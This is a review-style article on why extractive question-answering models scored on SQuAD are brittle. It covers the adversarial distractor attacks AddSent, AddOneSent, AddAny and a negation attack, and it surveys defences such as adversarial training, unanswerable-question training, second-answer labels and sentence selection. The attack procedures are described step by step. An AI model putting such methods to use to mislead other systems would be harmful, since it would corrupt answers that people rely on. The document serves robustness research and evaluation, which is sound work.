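# Robust Training and Alternative Architectures for Brittle Question Answering Models

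## How reading comprehension models are scored and attacked

Reading comprehension, in natural language processing, is the task of answering a question about a passage of text. In its extractive form, the answer is a span, a run of words copied from the passage. By 2018, neural networks had reached human-level scores on the best-known test of this kind. But they often answer wrongly when someone adds a sentence to the passage or rewords the question, even if the change would hardly trouble a human reader. Researchers call a model with this weakness brittle. In 2020, after having people attack one of these models, Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli named robust training methods and alternative architectures as remedies for future work, though researchers had been working on both since 2017.

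### The task and its scores

The test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe how they built it and give a sample passage about rain. The passage defines precipitation as any product of condensing atmospheric water vapour "that falls under gravity", then lists drizzle, sleet, hail and other forms. One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause rather than a place.

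Crowdworkers had about four minutes per Wikipedia paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers. They saw reminders to use their own words and could not copy and paste. They wrote 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Every question has an answer in its passage, so the dataset doesn't test whether a model can recognize an unanswerable question.

The two standard measures are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap, treating each answer as an unordered bag of words. Precision P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that the model returned, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City". Two of the model's three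 words are in the reference, so P = 2/3, and both reference words are in the answer, so R = 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1)/(2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while EM is 0.

Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Each development and test question has at least three human answers, and the model gets its highest score against any of them. If one annotator had highlighted "New York City", the answer above would have earned full marks on both measures. The reported F1 is the average over all questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

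Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by treating the second human answer to each question as a prediction and the remaining ones as references, which gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". For version 1.1, which most later work uses, the leaderboard lists human performance as 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. The crowdworkers were advised to answer five questions in two minutes. These scores largely measure how well they agreed on where an answer begins and ends, so a model can exceed these scores without reading better than people do.

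### The models

*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, one of four models that recur in the research on brittleness. BiDAF is a recurrent network, which processes the words of the passage and the question in sequence. An attention layer then compares every passage word with every question word, and the output layers give each passage word a probability of starting the answer and of ending it. BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters and scored 68.0 EM and 77.3 F1 on the SQuAD test set.

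The others are pretrained transformers, networks that relate all the words of a text to one another at every layer and that learn from a large body of ordinary text before any training on questions. To pretrain BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the word pieces in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds only two vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. The larger BERT has 340 million parameters. An ensemble (several trained copies with their outputs combined) reached 87.4 EM and 93.2 F1 on the test set, above the human figures.

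*RoBERTa* (2019) keeps BERT's approach but improves the pretraining. Its model scored 94.6 F1 on the SQuAD development set, compared with 90.9 for a single large BERT. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) changes the pretraining task. A small generator network replaces some words of a text with plausible alternatives, and the main network learns to judge whether each word is original or a replacement. ELECTRA scored 94.9. According to Clark and colleagues' compute figures, RoBERTa used about seventeen times as much pretraining compute as BERT, and ELECTRA used about as much as RoBERTa. The network itself hardly changed across the three models, so a gain from BERT to ELECTRA comes mostly from pretraining rather than architecture.

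### Word matching and answer type

A model can score in the nineties while finding answers in a rather shallow way. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) describe a heuristic that chooses a span of the type the question asks for, close to words from the question. Their example question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage says that building took place in many palaces and churches, then lists three of them, each with its dates in brackets. A careful reader links the two sentences, but the heuristic finds "1688-1692" just by looking for a date next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

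To test this heuristic, Weissenborn and colleagues built FastQA, a recurrent network without the complex attention layer used in competing models. A basic version scored 58.2 F1 on the development set. Adding only a yes-or-no marker for whether each passage word appears in the question raised the score to 71.8. The finished system reached 77.1 F1 on the test set, nearly the same as BiDAF. The researchers then checked its answers by hand and judged that the heuristic accounted for about 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes.

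In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) gave BiDAF only the first four words of each SQuAD question, and it still scored 44.6 F1. With only the first word, it scored 14.9. The first four words can reveal more than the answer type, often including a name or a noun, so the higher score overstates how well a model can do from the type alone. But one word is enough for some questions, such as a "When" question about a passage that contains only one date. Sugawara and colleagues also found that for 76.3% of the questions, the answer is in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. When they used these two shortcuts to filter out easy questions, 15.7% of the set remained, and BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on those questions, compared with 77.2 overall.

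The instruction that crowdworkers use their own words evidently had limited effect. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that 53% of the words in a SQuAD question, and 20% of its word pairs, also occur in the passage. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a question about Tesla will usually contain the word "Tesla".

The evidence above shows that average F1 cannot distinguish a model that relies on the shortcuts from one that does not, because both would give the same answer to most SQuAD questions. It does not prove that a given model relies on them. Testing for that requires passages on which the shortcuts lead to a wrong answer.

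### Adversarial accuracy

Such inputs are adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines these as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. The attacks here are what the paper calls evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model. The paper also distinguishes a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters and gradients, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

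Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, turned this idea into a measure for SQuAD. Take a test set D of triples (p, q, a): a passage, a question and the correct answer. Let v be the F1 score of model f on one triple. Standard accuracy is the average

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f).

An adversary A is a function that takes a triple, and optionally the model, and returns an altered triple. Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered triples:

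Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f).

A model's score under attack is meaningful only if the adversary's examples meet two conditions. They must be valid, meaning that a human would still judge the stated answer correct for the altered passage and question; otherwise, an answer marked wrong may not be the model's error. They must also be close, in some sense, to the originals, or the attack would amount to a different test. Jia and Liang define "close" only loosely, and a stricter definition is hard to give for text because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

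The formula defines adversarial accuracy with respect to a particular adversary A. A model therefore has a separate adversarial accuracy for each adversary, and high accuracy against one does not guarantee high accuracy against another.

Jia and Liang targeted overstability, a model's failure to react when a change to the text alters its meaning. In their example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ in two words and report different events, but an overstable model treats them as the same. The usual attack in image recognition exploits the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which a model reacts to a change that leaves the meaning intact. It adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and the model's label changes. The counterpart in language would be a paraphrase that changes the model's answer.

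They chose overstability partly for a practical reason. Generating paraphrases automatically is risky because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which can make the example invalid. It is easier to leave the passage and question unchanged and append a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. If a passage says that Tesla left for Prague, adding a sentence about Tadakatsu and Chicago does not change the correct answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?".

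### AddSent, AddOneSent and AddAny

The main attack, AddSent, produces its distractor in four steps, which Jia and Liang illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with nearby words in a vector space of word meanings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program gives up and returns the original example.
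2. Make a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The researchers defined 26 types and fixed one fake answer for each by hand. Here the type calls for "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about fifty hand-written grammatical rules. The outcome is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence independently, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

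AddSent tries each approved sentence (up to five) on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it is a black-box attack that needs only a few queries. AddOneSent appends one approved sentence at random without querying the model, so the altered passages are the same for every model.

AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and changes them one at a time. At each position, it tries twenty random common words plus every word in the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1. The search requires many queries and access to the model's probabilities over possible answers, as well as its final choice. The resulting text is gibberish full of words from the question. A variant, AddCommon, tries only common words, without adding the question's words to the candidates.

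Jia and Liang developed the attacks on single and ensemble versions of two recurrent models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They measured F1 on 1,000 random questions from the development set.

| | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
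| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | – |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | – |

The four models' average F1 fell from 75.7 to 31.3 under AddSent and to 6.7 under AddAny. Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the highest score under attack was 46.6.

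The fall in the human score from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent partly reflects the scoring method, which takes the worst result over as many as five versions of an example, and people make occasional slips on any version. AddOneSent uses one version per question, so it gives a fairer comparison, and humans lost only 3.4 points on it. Humans and models also make different kinds of errors. When an AddSent sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, models had picked a span inside that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for humans. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found only one distractor that could pass for a real answer to its question. The validity condition therefore seems to hold well enough to support the main result.

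Word matching appears to have helped the models when they answered correctly despite the attack. The question and original passage shared four consecutive words in 41.5% of the examples that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The models were also less likely to fail on short questions, presumably because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it.

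AddSent examples also transfer between models much better than AddAny examples. AddSent sentences chosen against one of the four models reduced the other three to between 31.6 and 40.3 F1, about as low as a direct attack did. Models given AddAny word strings made for a different model usually scored 45 F1 or more. Much of the near-total collapse under AddAny therefore comes from fitting the search to one particular model, whereas AddSent exploits a weakness that the models share. All sixteen models tested predate BERT, so the figures provide a baseline for later systems but don't show how those systems perform.

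### Three tests of a defence

AddSent has habits of its own. It always puts the distractor at the end of the passage, and it draws its fake answers from a short fixed list ("Jeff Dean" whenever the answer is a person). A model that learned to skip the last sentence and to reject those few answers would score well against AddSent with no better grasp of the text, and Jia and Liang suspected just this when they retrained BiDAF on such examples. What a defence has achieved thus depends on the attack that follows it, and three attacks make increasingly heavy demands:

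- **The attack used in training.** The model faces fresh examples from the same procedure that supplied its training examples, or that its designers had in mind.
- **A changed version of that attack.** The idea stays the same while incidental features differ, for instance the place of the distractor or the list of fake answers. A model that has merely fitted those features will fail here.
- **A person free to try anything.** Someone writes passages or questions with the aim of making this particular model fail, and can switch tactics as soon as one stops working. No list of known attacks covers what people will come up with. Validity also becomes harder to secure, because people can write unfair questions, and others have to check them.

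Robust training and alternative architectures have to be judged by these tests. A better score against the attack used in training is weak evidence that a model will resist a person determined to fool it.

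## Training on inserted distractors and unanswerable questions, 2017 to 2018, and later tests

The simplest defence against AddSent is to add its distractors to the training data. Jia and Liang tried this in the paper that introduced the attack, and the way it failed shaped much of the later work.

### Retraining BiDAF on AddSent

The full attack was too expensive to run on the whole training set because crowdworkers had to correct every sentence. Jia and Liang therefore ran only the automatic steps, which gave them one uncorrected, sometimes ungrammatical distractor per training example. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples, and trained a second copy on the original examples alone as a control.

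They tested both copies on AddSent and on a variant called AddSentMod. The variant puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end, and it uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

| Test set (F1) | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD plus distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

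Retraining raised F1 by 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 points on AddSentMod, and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary passages. The control model scored about the same on both attacks, so AddSentMod is not inherently harder. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

The model probably combined these two shortcuts with other cues. Some ordinary passages have the answer in their last sentence, so a model that always skipped that sentence would have lost more than 0.7 points on ordinary passages.

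The distractors also stayed fixed throughout training, so once BiDAF had found a shortcut, the data didn't change to penalize it. In image recognition, adversarial training usually generates new examples against the current model at every step. Gradients make this fast for images, but Jia and Liang considered it infeasible for their attack because it was so slow.

### AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tried to remove both shortcuts from the data. Their program, AddSentDiverse, builds distractors much as AddSent does but inserts them at random positions in the passage. It also picks each fake answer at random from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, so the fake answer to a question about a place can be any place in that set.

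The model was a stronger version of BiDAF. It added a self-attention layer, which compares the passage's words with one another, and ELMo, a pretrained network whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data. Besides AddSent and AddSentMod, the tests included AddSentPrepend, which only moves the distractor to the start, and AddSentRandom, which inserts it anywhere.

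| Training data (F1) | Original passages | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The middle row shows the 2017 failure again in a better model and separates its two causes. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored between 76 and 78 on every variant. On AddSent itself, it scored 2.6 points below the AddSent-trained model, so a comparison on AddSent alone would have favoured the worse defence.

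Wang and Bansal also ran tests that varied only the distractor's placement. A model trained with the distractor always first scored 79.81 on AddSentPrepend and 60.22 on AddSent. Training with it always last reversed the pattern. Random placement gave 77.38 and 76.33. They reasoned that a network reading in both directions can learn how far the distractor is from either end of the passage. If so, training with the distractor always in sixth place should protect mostly against appended distractors, because the sixth sentence of a SQuAD passage is often near the end. As predicted, that model scored higher on AddSent (77.73) than on AddSentPrepend (64.42). With the distractor in third place, the scores were much closer, at 75.47 and 72.79.

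Their last change was to the model's inputs. Word vectors learned from context distinguish antonyms poorly, since words like "foreign" and "domestic" occur in similar sentences. Wang and Bansal therefore gave every word two yes-or-no markers, which show whether the other text (the question for a passage word, the passage for a question word) contains a synonym or an antonym of it. The markers made little difference after ordinary training, raising F1 on AddSent from 42.45 to 44.60. Combined with AddSentDiverse, they raised it from 76.95 to 78.91, and F1 on ordinary passages recovered from 83.49 to 84.49. Wang and Bansal suggest that SQuAD alone has too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use the markers. But the markers come from WordNet, the dictionary database from which AddSent takes its antonyms, so the gain may be smaller against antonyms from other sources.

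All four attacks in the table insert one sentence built from an altered question. They vary the sentence's position and the fake answer, and the defence clearly works against those changes. They leave out paraphrased questions, AddAny's gibberish, passages with several distractors and anything a person might write. Wang and Bansal say only that they hope their methods extend to other attacks that insert text.

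Later researchers extended the range of training attacks. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) builds on AddSentDiverse by varying both the number and the position of distractors. It also adds paraphrased questions, paraphrased answer sentences, and passages from which a program has removed the answer. One of its attacks puts the correct answer string inside the distractor and penalizes the model for choosing it there. Training on these attacks significantly increased robustness. *Power in Numbers* (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, to write up to five distractors per question, a job that would once have needed rules and crowdworkers.

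Some evidence suggests that training on one attack can help against another. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) reports that RoBERTa improved on AddSent after training on a different attack, Distractor Extraction, possibly because it came to rely less on matching text. Training on Distractor Extraction also helped moderately against Distractor Generation, but those two attacks share a format.

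An approach that needs less training is to fine-tune an already trained model on a few adversarial examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) used this as a diagnostic in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. If a few examples remove the difficulty, the original training data probably just had a gap, but if the difficulty persists, the model itself may be limited. Fine-tuning on Jia and Liang's adversarial questions improved scores on them but reduced accuracy on the original dataset, according to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) adds that Liu, Schwartz and Smith suspected their model of overfitting to artifacts of the adversarial set, a problem BiDAF also had.

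### Questions without an answer

SQuAD 1.1 guarantees that every question has an answer in its passage, so a model can choose the most plausible span without checking whether it answers the question. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) considered this guarantee one cause of the brittleness. Their SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs, and a model must abstain when the passage gives no answer.

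AddSent keeps the question and adds a near match to the passage, whereas the writer of an unanswerable question of this kind keeps the passage and words the question so that the existing text is only a near match. For example, one passage mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, but doesn't name the treaty. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" therefore has no answer in the passage, although the name of the Act looks like one.

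Crowdworkers writing the unanswerable questions had to refer to things in the paragraph and make sure it contained a plausible answer of the right type. Without these rules, a model could spot such questions by their low word overlap with the paragraph or by the lack of any suitable name or date. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the questions. The writer had swapped a name, number or date in 21%, used an antonym in 20%, and added or dropped a negation in 9%. Another 24% asked for something the paragraph did not settle, and 7% turned out to be answerable.

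The best of three recurrent models scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a program that always abstains. The same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues also retrained the model after replacing the human-written unanswerable questions with ones generated by AddSent's alteration rules. It then scored 89.6 F1 on the development articles, compared with 67.6 for the human-written set. A model can quickly learn to recognize the few edits that a program makes, but people's questions vary much more and remained hard even after training on tens of thousands of them. Pretrained transformers have since passed the human score.

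### Unanswerable questions as a defence against distractors

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested whether learning to reject near matches also helps models resist distractors inserted into a passage. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a BERT variant pretrained to predict whole runs of masked words) on either version of SQuAD, then added an AddOneSent-style distractor to passages with answerable questions. None of the models had seen such insertions in training.

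| F1 under attack | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions changed the errors RoBERTa made under attack, although the model lost more right answers overall. When trained on SQuAD 1.1, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. After training on SQuAD 2.0, it did so on only 8.0%, but it switched from the right answer to "unanswerable" on another 20.5%. The new training had taught it to reject the distractor but not to return to the correct sentence.

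When models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained under attack, the right answer was often their second choice. After Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, all three of these models did better under attack than their SQuAD 1.1 counterparts, by 4.6 to 7.2 points. Without an attack, the two models in each pair scored within 0.2 points of each other. On five datasets from other sources, mean F1 under attack was 42.3 for the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 39.3 for those trained on SQuAD 1.1. On one of the five, HotpotQA, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 still scored lower under attack, but by less than they did without it.

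This gain is much smaller than that of AddSentDiverse, but it comes from training on a different kind of example, so memorized positions or fake answers cannot explain it. The two kinds of example do share some edits, since AddSent and the crowdworkers both swap names and use antonyms. Forcing the model to answer also requires knowing in advance that the question is answerable, which is impossible when a system receives both answerable and unanswerable questions.

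Tran and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits the models' tendency to abstain. It turns the question into a statement, puts "not" before an adjective, and adds the result to the passage. For a question about which choice "is typically left independent", the added sentence is "base64 choice is typically left not independent". This sentence plainly contradicts the question, and a reader can ignore it. The three models trained on SQuAD 2.0, with abstention allowed, lost between 57 and 61 F1 points. They switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of all questions. Training on SQuAD 2.0 had probably replaced one shortcut with another, in which the models find the sentence most similar to the question and judge answerability by that sentence alone.

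### A second correct answer

A follow-up, Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, traces the new shortcut to an assumption built into both versions of SQuAD, namely that a question has one answer or none. Under that assumption, a model that has found the sentence most relevant to the question has no reason to examine the rest of the passage. They therefore gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second answer, in four steps:

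1. Pair each question with ten other passages and let ten trained models answer it there.
2. Take the span that the models pick most often, provided it hardly overlaps with the true answer.
3. Have GPT-3.5-Turbo combine the question and this span into a statement.
4. Insert the statement at a random place in the original passage and label both answers as correct.

The inserted statements are usually false, but within the altered passage they answer the question. For example, one passage about the 1948 convention on genocide includes the inserted sentence "In 1948, Resolution 46/3 established genocide as a prosecutable act."

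Tran and Kretchmar also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A BERT-style model gives the token at position k a start score s_k and an end score e_k, and the span from i to j scores s_i + e_j. The usual loss treats an unanswerable question as if its answer were a special token at the start of the input. The new loss adds a term, computed separately for each token, that pushes all the scores below zero when there is no answer. The model abstains if the highest s_i + e_j is negative.

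They trained the same three transformers on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on answerable questions. The mean F1 scores were:

| Training method | No attack | AddOneSent | Negation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New loss only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

The second answers account for all of the improvement under attack. The new loss raised F1 from 47.3 to 61.7 on unanswerable questions that were not written to mislead a model. The full method lost 4.9 points on ordinary answerable questions and gained 5.0 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable ones. On SQuAD 1.1, where models never need to abstain, second answers without the new loss raised F1 on AddOneSent from 66.7 to 73.8 and lowered ordinary F1 by only 0.2. This supports the explanation that models had been relying on the single-answer assumption.

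The training sentences resemble the attacks, since both are inserted statements that echo the question and offer another answer. But the labels are opposite. The model learns to accept the inserted answer, so it cannot have become robust by learning to skip inserted sentences. The method for making second answers also does not call for negated statements, so the rise from 29.7 to 62.0 is more impressive than a gain on an attack used in training would be. However, Tran and Kretchmar had both helped design the negation attack a year earlier, and its success partly motivated the new method. The experiment shows that they fixed a known weakness, and an attack devised after the fix would be a harder test.

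### Near-parity on AddSent in 2026

The highest scores come from a January 2026 preprint, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026). It reports 89.89 EM on AddSent and 90.73 on ordinary SQuAD questions, and calls this near-parity.

They first sorted the errors of ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, into overlapping categories. Negation accounted for 40.4% of the errors and entity substitution, in which the model picks the wrong name, place or date, for 29.9%. The figure for negation is surprisingly high, because AddSent swaps names and antonyms and has no step that inserts "not". Jia and Liang checked 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble and found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17. The negation category may include many passages that merely contain a negation word.

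Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh then mixed clean SQuAD examples and AddSent examples in five proportions. A mix of 80% clean and 20% adversarial examples gave the best AddSent score, raising ELECTRA-small from 53.99 to 66.57 EM, but it reduced the model's score on ordinary questions from 78.16 to 62.85. When half the data was adversarial, both scores fell below 53. ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, improved on both tests.

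| ELECTRA-base (EM) | SQuAD | AddSent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on SQuAD only | 85.46 | 68.90 | 16.56 |
| 80/20 mix | 89.97 | 88.43 | 1.54 |
| Mix plus extra training on negation | 90.07 | 88.93 | 1.14 |
| Mix plus entity-guided loss | 90.73 | 89.89 | 0.84 |

The entity-guided loss is contrastive, meaning that it trains the model to score the right answer above specific wrong ones. A program finds up to five other entities in the passage of the same type as the answer, such as other dates. If S is the model's score for the correct span and S₁ to S_N are its scores for the wrong entities, the added loss is

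L_contrastive = −log [exp(S) / (exp(S) + Σ exp(S_i))].

This term is small when the correct span far outscores the others. Training minimizes an equal mixture of it and the ordinary question answering loss, with extra weight on passages rich in entities. The idea fits the way AddSent misleads a model, but it added only 1.46 points to the AddSent score, after mixing in AddSent examples had already added 19.53.

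The reported tests use only attacks that were included in training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh leave AddOneSent, SQuAD 2.0 and human-written adversarial questions to future work. They report closing 94.9% of the gap, from 16.56 points to 0.84. By the same measure, BiDAF's gap shrank by 89% in 2017, from 41.0 F1 points to 4.7, but it widened again to 35.9 on AddSentMod. The entity-guided loss might even encourage one of the old shortcuts, because a model can lower the loss by learning that "Jeff Dean" is always a wrong answer.

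In one experiment, they added four more kinds of distractor to the training mix, including paraphrases and negated statements, and ELECTRA-base's AddSent score dropped from 88.43 to 86.12. They took this as a reason to prefer larger models to more varied data. But training with AddSentDiverse also lowered the AddSent score slightly, while raising the AddSentMod score by about 30 points. A small loss on the attack used in training is therefore little evidence about whether variety helps elsewhere, and the experiment would be worth repeating with AddSentMod.

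Even the AddSent score is uncertain, since the preprint does not explain how it separated training examples from test examples. Its error analysis covers 3,560 AddSent examples, whereas the original attack used 1,000 SQuAD questions with up to five distractors each. Many questions must therefore appear in several versions, and a random split would put near-copies on both sides. The preprint also mentions training on 10,570 SQuAD examples, the same size as the development set on which it measures ordinary accuracy. If the two sets overlap, the scores partly measure memorization, but the matching size could be a coincidence, and ELECTRA-small's drop on ordinary questions is evidence against an overlap.

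## Changing the structure of the model, 2017 to 2021

Other researchers changed the model's design instead of adding distractors to its training data, for example by controlling which words the network compares or how much of the question an answer has to match. They trained their models on ordinary SQuAD questions without AddSent examples, so the models could not memorize where the distractor goes or which fake answers it uses. But most of these researchers knew about AddSent and could choose a design with it in mind.

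### Mnemonic Reader and self-alignment

Mnemonic Reader, a recurrent model, came out in 2017 before Jia and Liang published the AddSent attack, yet it resisted the attack better than any other model they tested. The single version scored 46.6 F1 under AddSent and the ensemble 46.2, while the next best of the sixteen models scored 40.3. High accuracy on ordinary passages does not explain the lead. An ensemble of ReasoNet, another recurrent model, scored 81.1 on ordinary passages, compared with 78.5 for the single Mnemonic Reader, but fell to 39.4 under AddSent.

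Jia and Liang suggested that the self-alignment layer might be responsible. This layer compares the words of the passage with one another. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, give the formula. If h_i is the network's vector for the i-th passage word after it has taken the question into account, the similarity of two passage words is

B_ij = f(h_i, h_j) when i ≠ j, and 0 when i = j.

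The network turns these similarities into weights and combines each word's vector with a weighted mix of the others. A word at the start of the passage can thus affect one at the end without its information passing through every word in between.

One of Jia and Liang's examples shows why this could help. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The passage first describes Peyton Manning as the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The next sentence names John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, as the previous record holder, but doesn't call him a quarterback. AddSent appends "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the BiDAF ensemble changes its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. A model that connects the two sentences about the record has more evidence for Elway, and Jia and Liang supposed that it would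 be more confident in the right answer than in the fake one.

They did not test this by removing the layer, and other results make the explanation doubtful. Wang and Bansal's strengthened BiDAF also had a self-attention layer, plus ELMo's pretrained word vectors, but scored only 42.45 F1 on AddSent after ordinary training. A self-attention layer is evidently not enough to reproduce Mnemonic Reader's result.

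Hu and colleagues' extended model, the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, reached 58.5 F1 on AddSent and 67.0 on AddOneSent. It aligns the question and passage three times. After the first round, it treats two words as more similar if they attended to the same parts of the text in the previous round. The model also uses ELMo and a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards overlap with the reference answer. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of individual components only on ordinary questions, where removing the memory of earlier attention lowered F1 by 0.5 and removing reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.9. They did not test the model without ELMo, so the twelve-point gain on AddSent could come from structure, pretraining or both. They ran their adversarial tests on the two fixed sets and did not have people attack the model live.

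### Selecting sentences before reading

A more direct way to deal with a distractor is to keep it from the model that extracts the answer. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, first checked how much text a question needs. Of 50 random SQuAD questions, 90% needed one sentence, 6% two, and 2% three or more. The remaining 2% had no answer even in the full paragraph. They therefore trained a selector to choose sentences for a separate reader.

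The selector processes each sentence separately. For every word in the sentence, an attention layer computes a weighted mix of the question's words, and a recurrent network encodes the word together with this mix. The selector then compares the encoded words with a summary of the question and scores how likely the sentence is to contain the answer. During training, Min and colleagues normalized these scores across the sentences of a paragraph. They also treated a sentence as a wrong choice if the reader's answer from it earned no credit, even if the sentence contained the correct answer. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the selector's highest-scoring sentence was the answer sentence 91.2% of the time, compared with 81.2% for a method based on weighted word overlap.

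Min and colleagues tested the selector with DCN+, a strong recurrent reader, and with the simpler S-Reader. In the last condition for each reader, they supplied the sentence known to contain the answer.

| Reader (F1) | Text it receives | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN+ | Whole passage | 83.1 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| DCN+ | Selector's first choice | 79.2 | 59.7 | 67.5 |
| DCN+ | Known answer sentence | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
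| S-Reader | Whole passage | 79.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | Selector's first choice | 78.7 | 58.5 | 66.5 |
| S-Reader | Known answer sentence | 84.3 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Sentence selection raised DCN+'s score by 7.1 points on AddSent but lowered it by 3.9 on ordinary passages. S-Reader gained only 0.8 points on AddSent and lost 1.2 on ordinary passages. The selector has the same kind of encoder as S-Reader and starts from weights trained for S-Reader, so the two may tend to select the same wrong sentences. Letting the selector pass on more than one sentence reduced the drop on ordinary passages to 2.5 points for DCN+ and 0.1 for S-Reader, but the adversarial tests used only the selector's top sentence.

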